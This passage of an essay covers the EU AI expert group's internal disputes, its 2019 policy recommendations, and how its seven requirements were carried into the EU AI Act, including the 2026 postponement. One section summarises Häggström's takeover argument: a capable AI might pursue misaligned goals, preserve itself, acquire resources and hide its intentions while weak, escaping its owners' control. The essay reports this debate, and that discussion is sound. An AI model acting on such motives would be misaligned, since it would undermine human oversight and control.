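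If the report is accurate, Dignum and Floridi used the same kind of pressure that Metzinger attributes to industry in the dispute over red lines. But the sides were different, because opinions on AGI often cut across the stakeholder groups. Smuha writes that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents belonged among them. Having made money from technology did not determine a person's view. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reported that the original members included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Tallinn has long funded research on existential risk, the risk that AI or another danger could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

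Klöver and Fanta give no detailed reason for Dignum's opposition, but her published work suggests one. She holds that only people can bear responsibility for AI, so she may have thought that a passage about machines with their own moral judgement would lead readers to conclude that machines can bear it too. This is an inference from her general position, and the concern raised in the draft was itself that moral agents might weaken human responsibility.

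### Dignum's debate with Häggström

Dignum took up the subject again in October 2023, in a panel debate with Häggström about whether AI could take over from humans. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) uses the debate as a typical example of how AI ethicists argue against existential risk. He thinks they rarely explain why they dismiss it, and that the explanations they do give "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". Häggström was judging a debate he took part in, and he had sided with Metzinger in 2019.

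Häggström's own argument has three steps. First, people could build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Second, such a machine may arrive fairly soon. Third, it may pursue goals quite different from ours unless its developers align them with human values. He supports the third step with two ideas from the literature. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any would give a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and hide its intentions while it is still weak. He accepts that none of this is proven, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

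In 2022, Dignum described AI systems as tools under the full control of their owners or users. Häggström can agree with her that the owners are responsible, but he denies that they will necessarily stay in control, and his argument depends on that denial. Holding owners responsible does not rebut his argument, because they would be just as responsible after losing control. Dignum's side needs a reason to expect that people will be able to correct or switch off very capable systems.

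Häggström also examines a common complaint among AI ethicists, that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms such as bias. He cites an analysis which found that attention to AI ethics increased in the months after two widely reported open letters on AI risk in spring 2023. He also cites an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. He calls this evidence preliminary. His argument is weaker when he looks for psychological reasons why ethicists dismiss the risk, because poor arguments in a panel debate do not show that better ones don't exist. He describes this part of the essay as its most speculative.

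The members who thought AGI unrealistic in 2019 held a common view. Häggström notes that even in 2020 and 2021, people who took the prospect seriously tended to expect it decades later, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. The guidelines' description of AI as "domain-specific" is now out of date. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, prove mathematical theorems and help to design proteins. Whether an AI system could be conscious is still an open question. But the draft also placed AI that helps to develop its successors in "the very distant future", and AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, under human direction.

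## How much of the group's work reached the EU AI Act?

In its Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, the expert group called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, a ban it had left out of the Ethics Guidelines less than three months earlier. It also urged lawmakers to define red lines with stakeholders. Because the group addressed these recommendations to policymakers, they bear more directly on the AI Act than the guidelines do.

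### What the group recommended

The 33 recommendations fill two chapters. The first covers the four areas where the group expected AI to do the most good. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists these as society, the private sector, the public sector and research. The second chapter covers the data, skills, rules and money needed to achieve those benefits.

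The group wanted new rules to be stricter for riskier systems. For especially risky ones it favoured precaution, which means restricting a use before anyone has proved that it does harm. Inside Privacy reported that the group also asked lawmakers to check existing laws for gaps and to consider a compulsory "Trustworthy AI assessment" for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. This would have made something like the voluntary checklist a legal requirement.

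ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists the fifteen most eye-catching proposals. Besides the scoring ban, the group wanted governments to refrain from mass surveillance, counter commercial surveillance, and avoid unjustified tracking and profiling by biometric recognition. It also opposed legal personality for AI systems and robots, the status that allows a company to own property and go to court in its own name. If a robot had that status, its maker could try to shift liability for any damage onto the robot. Dignum's view that only people can bear responsibility also supports rejecting legal personality for AI, but ALLAI credits its three founders only with contributing to the document as a whole.

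The group wanted schools to strengthen critical thinking, judgement and empathy, and employers to consult workers about AI. It also asked for more research funding with less bureaucracy, and financial support to help smaller companies adopt AI.

### Critics from both sides

In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights organisation Access Now found the recommendations too weak to enforce human rights, although its policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the group. Chivot (2019), by contrast, thought the group had put too much weight on ethics and missed a chance to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Her statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, did welcome the proposals on talent and on "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.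 Her criticism about the GDPR is only partly fair, because the group had asked whether data protection rules were too rigid about researchers' access to public data.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) saw significant deficits in how the group framed the problem, in whose expertise it represented, and in its silence about power and infrastructure. To illustrate the last point, a company that controls the software on millions of phones can steer what people see even if it collects little data about them, so rules about data would barely limit its power.

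The recommendations partly address Veale's criticism, because the group wanted competition authorities to consider a company's data advantages when they assess its market power. But a data advantage is not the same as control of infrastructure, so his main objection stands.

### The White Paper of 2020

When the group started work, the Commission was not planning a new law on AI. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the Commission's change of course to the legal gaps the group had pointed out, civil society's demands for binding rules, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Ursula von der Leyen added political pressure in July 2019 when, as the candidate for Commission president, she promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office.

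Within that period she delivered only a White Paper, a document in which the Commission sets out ideas for a law and invites comments. The paper, published on 19 February 2020, repeated the group's seven requirements and proposed legal duties on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight. These duties would apply only to high-risk systems, generally those where both the sector and the particular use were risky. A leaked earlier version had suggested a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published one called only for a "broad European debate", as MIT Technology Review reported.

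Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had purged the text of any substantive ethical position. They said it had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorial chairs in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and had left out autonomous weapons. It had also not waited for the group's final results, and members had to read about the White Paper in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

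Their account of the procedure reflects badly on the Commission. Their claim about ethics goes too far, because the proposed duties match several of the group's requirements, and they themselves praised the plan to assess risky systems before sale. They were more persuasive about the split by sector. They argued that applications drift from one sector to another and that anything without a high-risk label could enter the market unchecked. A year later, the Commission replaced the two-part test with a list of specific high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Systems outside the list are still exempt from most of the duties.

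### From the proposal to the final Act

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 is the clearest link between the group and the law. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission stated that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Ethics Guidelines. The Commission also calls the group's work "central" to its approach to AI, though it has reason to speak well of a group it appointed.

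In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament tried to extend the group's ideas beyond high-risk systems by adding an Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems. These were the group's requirements, except accountability, under almost identical names. Companies and other users would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow them. This commitment was weak, because the same article allowed high-risk systems to satisfy the principles by meeting their specific duties and created no new obligations for other systems.

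Negotiators dropped the article during talks with the member states. Its content moved to Recital 27, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The recital lists all seven requirements and describes them as "non-binding". Parliament had more success with the fundamental rights impact assessment, now Article 27, which resembles the step the group recommended organisations take before starting ALTAI. Negotiators agreed on the whole text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

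### The seven requirements in the Act

Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, calls the guidelines the "backbone" of the Act's approach to trustworthiness and writes that Articles 8 to 15 implement the seven requirements, but the articles support a more modest conclusion.

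| Requirement | Status in the Act | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding duty for high-risk systems | Article 14: people must be able to supervise, override and stop the system. Article 27: some users must assess its effects on fundamental rights. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding duty for high-risk systems | Article 9: risk management throughout the system's life. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. |
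| Privacy and data governance | Partial duty | Article 10: data quality and governance. Privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR. |
| Transparency | Binding duty for high-risk systems, and for some others | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions. Article 50: notice that one is dealing with AI, whatever the risk level. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partial duty | Article 10: detection and correction of bias in data. Article 95: voluntary codes on inclusive design and participation. |
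| Societal and environmental well-being | Recital or voluntary code only | Article 95; Recitals 27 and 165. |
| Accountability | Partial duty | Articles 11 and 12: records that authorities can inspect. Articles 85 and 86: complaints and explanations, but no right to compensation. |

Much of this follows from the kind of law the Act is. Smuha describes it as product safety legislation at heart, which treats AI systems as goods that manufacturers have to make safe. A manufacturer can test a system's accuracy before selling it, but can hardly test how millions of people using many such systems will affect democracy or the climate. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, but it sets no limit on it.

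The housing-benefit software in the earlier example would count as high-risk, so its provider would have to manage its risks, examine its data for bias, keep logs and let staff override its decisions. Before using it, the city would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The city would also have to appoint trained supervisors, tell applicants about the software and, on request, explain its role in a rejection. But no article sets a maximum for the gap in error rates between the two groups.

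### The return of the red lines

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI, which the Ethics Guidelines never did. The Act treats the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list of red lines very differently from one another.

The Act's rule on social scoring comes closest to what the group wanted. Governments and companies may not rate people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a city may score housing applicants on their income, but it may not reject them for their behaviour on social media.

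The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. Using it on recorded footage is legal but classed as high-risk. For covert AI, the Act requires disclosure, as the group had recommended in June 2019. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

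The legislators also went beyond the list, for example by banning emotion recognition at work and in education. Many others had pressed for bans, so the overlap does not prove that the group caused them. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, Smuha and colleagues (2021) wanted stronger protection against manipulation, social scoring and biometric identification than the Commission had proposed, and criticised the lack of any mechanism for revising the list of prohibitions. The Commission must now review the list every year, but changing it requires new legislation. The law includes prohibitions even though industry members kept the term "red lines" out of the guidelines.

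### Trustworthy or acceptably risky?

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2024 that the EU had conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts can judge whether a risk is acceptable, but citizens' trust in a benefits office that uses AI also depends on the office, and a certificate for the software may do little to change their minds. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems are.

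Ferrario calls this a "supposed conflation" and reads the Act more favourably. On his account, a system is trustworthy if it meets a set of commitments suited to its purpose, on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation. The provider documents these commitments before sale and monitors them afterwards. An unplanned change that affects compliance makes the system legally new, so it needs a new assessment.

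Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the developer retrains it on new data for about a month and adds fairness constraints. Its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians now consider it a different system, and some no longer trust it. A one-off risk assessment would miss this change, but the Act's duties to monitor and reassess could catch it. Ferrario acknowledges that the Act's preamble mentions "high levels of trustworthiness" but nothing in the Act explains how to measure them.

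He also leaves open whether the right people do the judging. In *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter, Smuha and Karen Yeung are sceptical of the law partly because it leaves so many crucial tasks to providers. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, much as organisations do with ALTAI, but under the Act authorities can demand the records and impose fines.

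The expert group's definition gives Laux and his co-authors some support, because the group expected a trustworthy system to do more than comply with the law. Meeting the Act's duties is therefore not enough to meet the group's standard.

### Dignum's assessment

Dignum welcomed the 2021 proposal but disagreed with its definition of AI, which relied on a list of techniques such as machine learning and statistical methods. In ALLAI's *EU's AI Regulation* (2021), she pointed out that some AI is "fully transparent, deterministic and explainable, but still invasive". She wanted the law to focus on a system's properties, results or impacts.

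The legislators later dropped the list. The final Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This is closer to Dignum's position, but the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover the kind of case she had in mind, such as a benefits office using a simple points system that intrudes on applicants' privacy.

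She also criticised the proposal's approach to bias, arguing that good data cannot guarantee fair outcomes because every design involves choices. The housing example supports her argument, since the gap between the groups grew when rejection letters came in only one language. The final Act still treats bias mainly as a data problem.

In *Draft AI Act*, Muller and Dignum offered legislators specific amendments. They found five elements of the guidelines missing from the high-risk rules: human agency, privacy, fairness, explainability, and environmental and social well-being. They also feared that the high-risk category could make controversial uses of AI seem normal, and they wanted to reserve some decisions in fields such as justice, healthcare and housing for people.

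The final text meets some of these demands. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions and adds systems meant to influence elections to the high-risk list, as the two had asked. It also tightens the rules on emotion recognition, but does not include the broad ban on biometric recognition that they wanted. It does not reserve a general class of decisions for people, although a non-binding recital in the preamble states that final decisions in court must remain human.

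Dignum rejects the claim that regulation hinders innovation, saying in 2021 that "when we regulate we are in much stronger position to drive innovation". Muller explained that rules create certainty and that a company knows its competitors face the same ones. Dignum added in 2022 that regulation could win public acceptance and steer developers away from "brute force", meaning ever more data and computing power, towards better methods. Increases in data and computing power have since advanced AI much further than her criticism suggested.

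Neither of them offered measurements. In *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, the Korean journalist Song (2026) cites an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year, which a large company can absorb far more easily than a start-up. Dignum's argument is strongest for markets such as healthcare, where customers may refuse to buy a system without some assurance that it is safe.

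### The position in December 2026

Muller's argument about certainty also depends on a stable timetable, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as benefits or hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament approved the Omnibus in June, stressing in its publication *AI Act* (2026) that the core of the original law, its main provisions and risk-based approach, was kept. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

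The Omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and adds a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate deepfakes, as Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation programme too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU has merely bought itself time.

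Dignum made the assessments above years before the postponement. They give it little support because she wants regulation to guide developers, which it can do only if they expect it to take effect. The Act's prohibitions, which the group could not agree on in its guidelines, have applied since February 2025. Most of the duties modelled on the seven requirements, which every member signed, will not bind anyone until the end of 2027.
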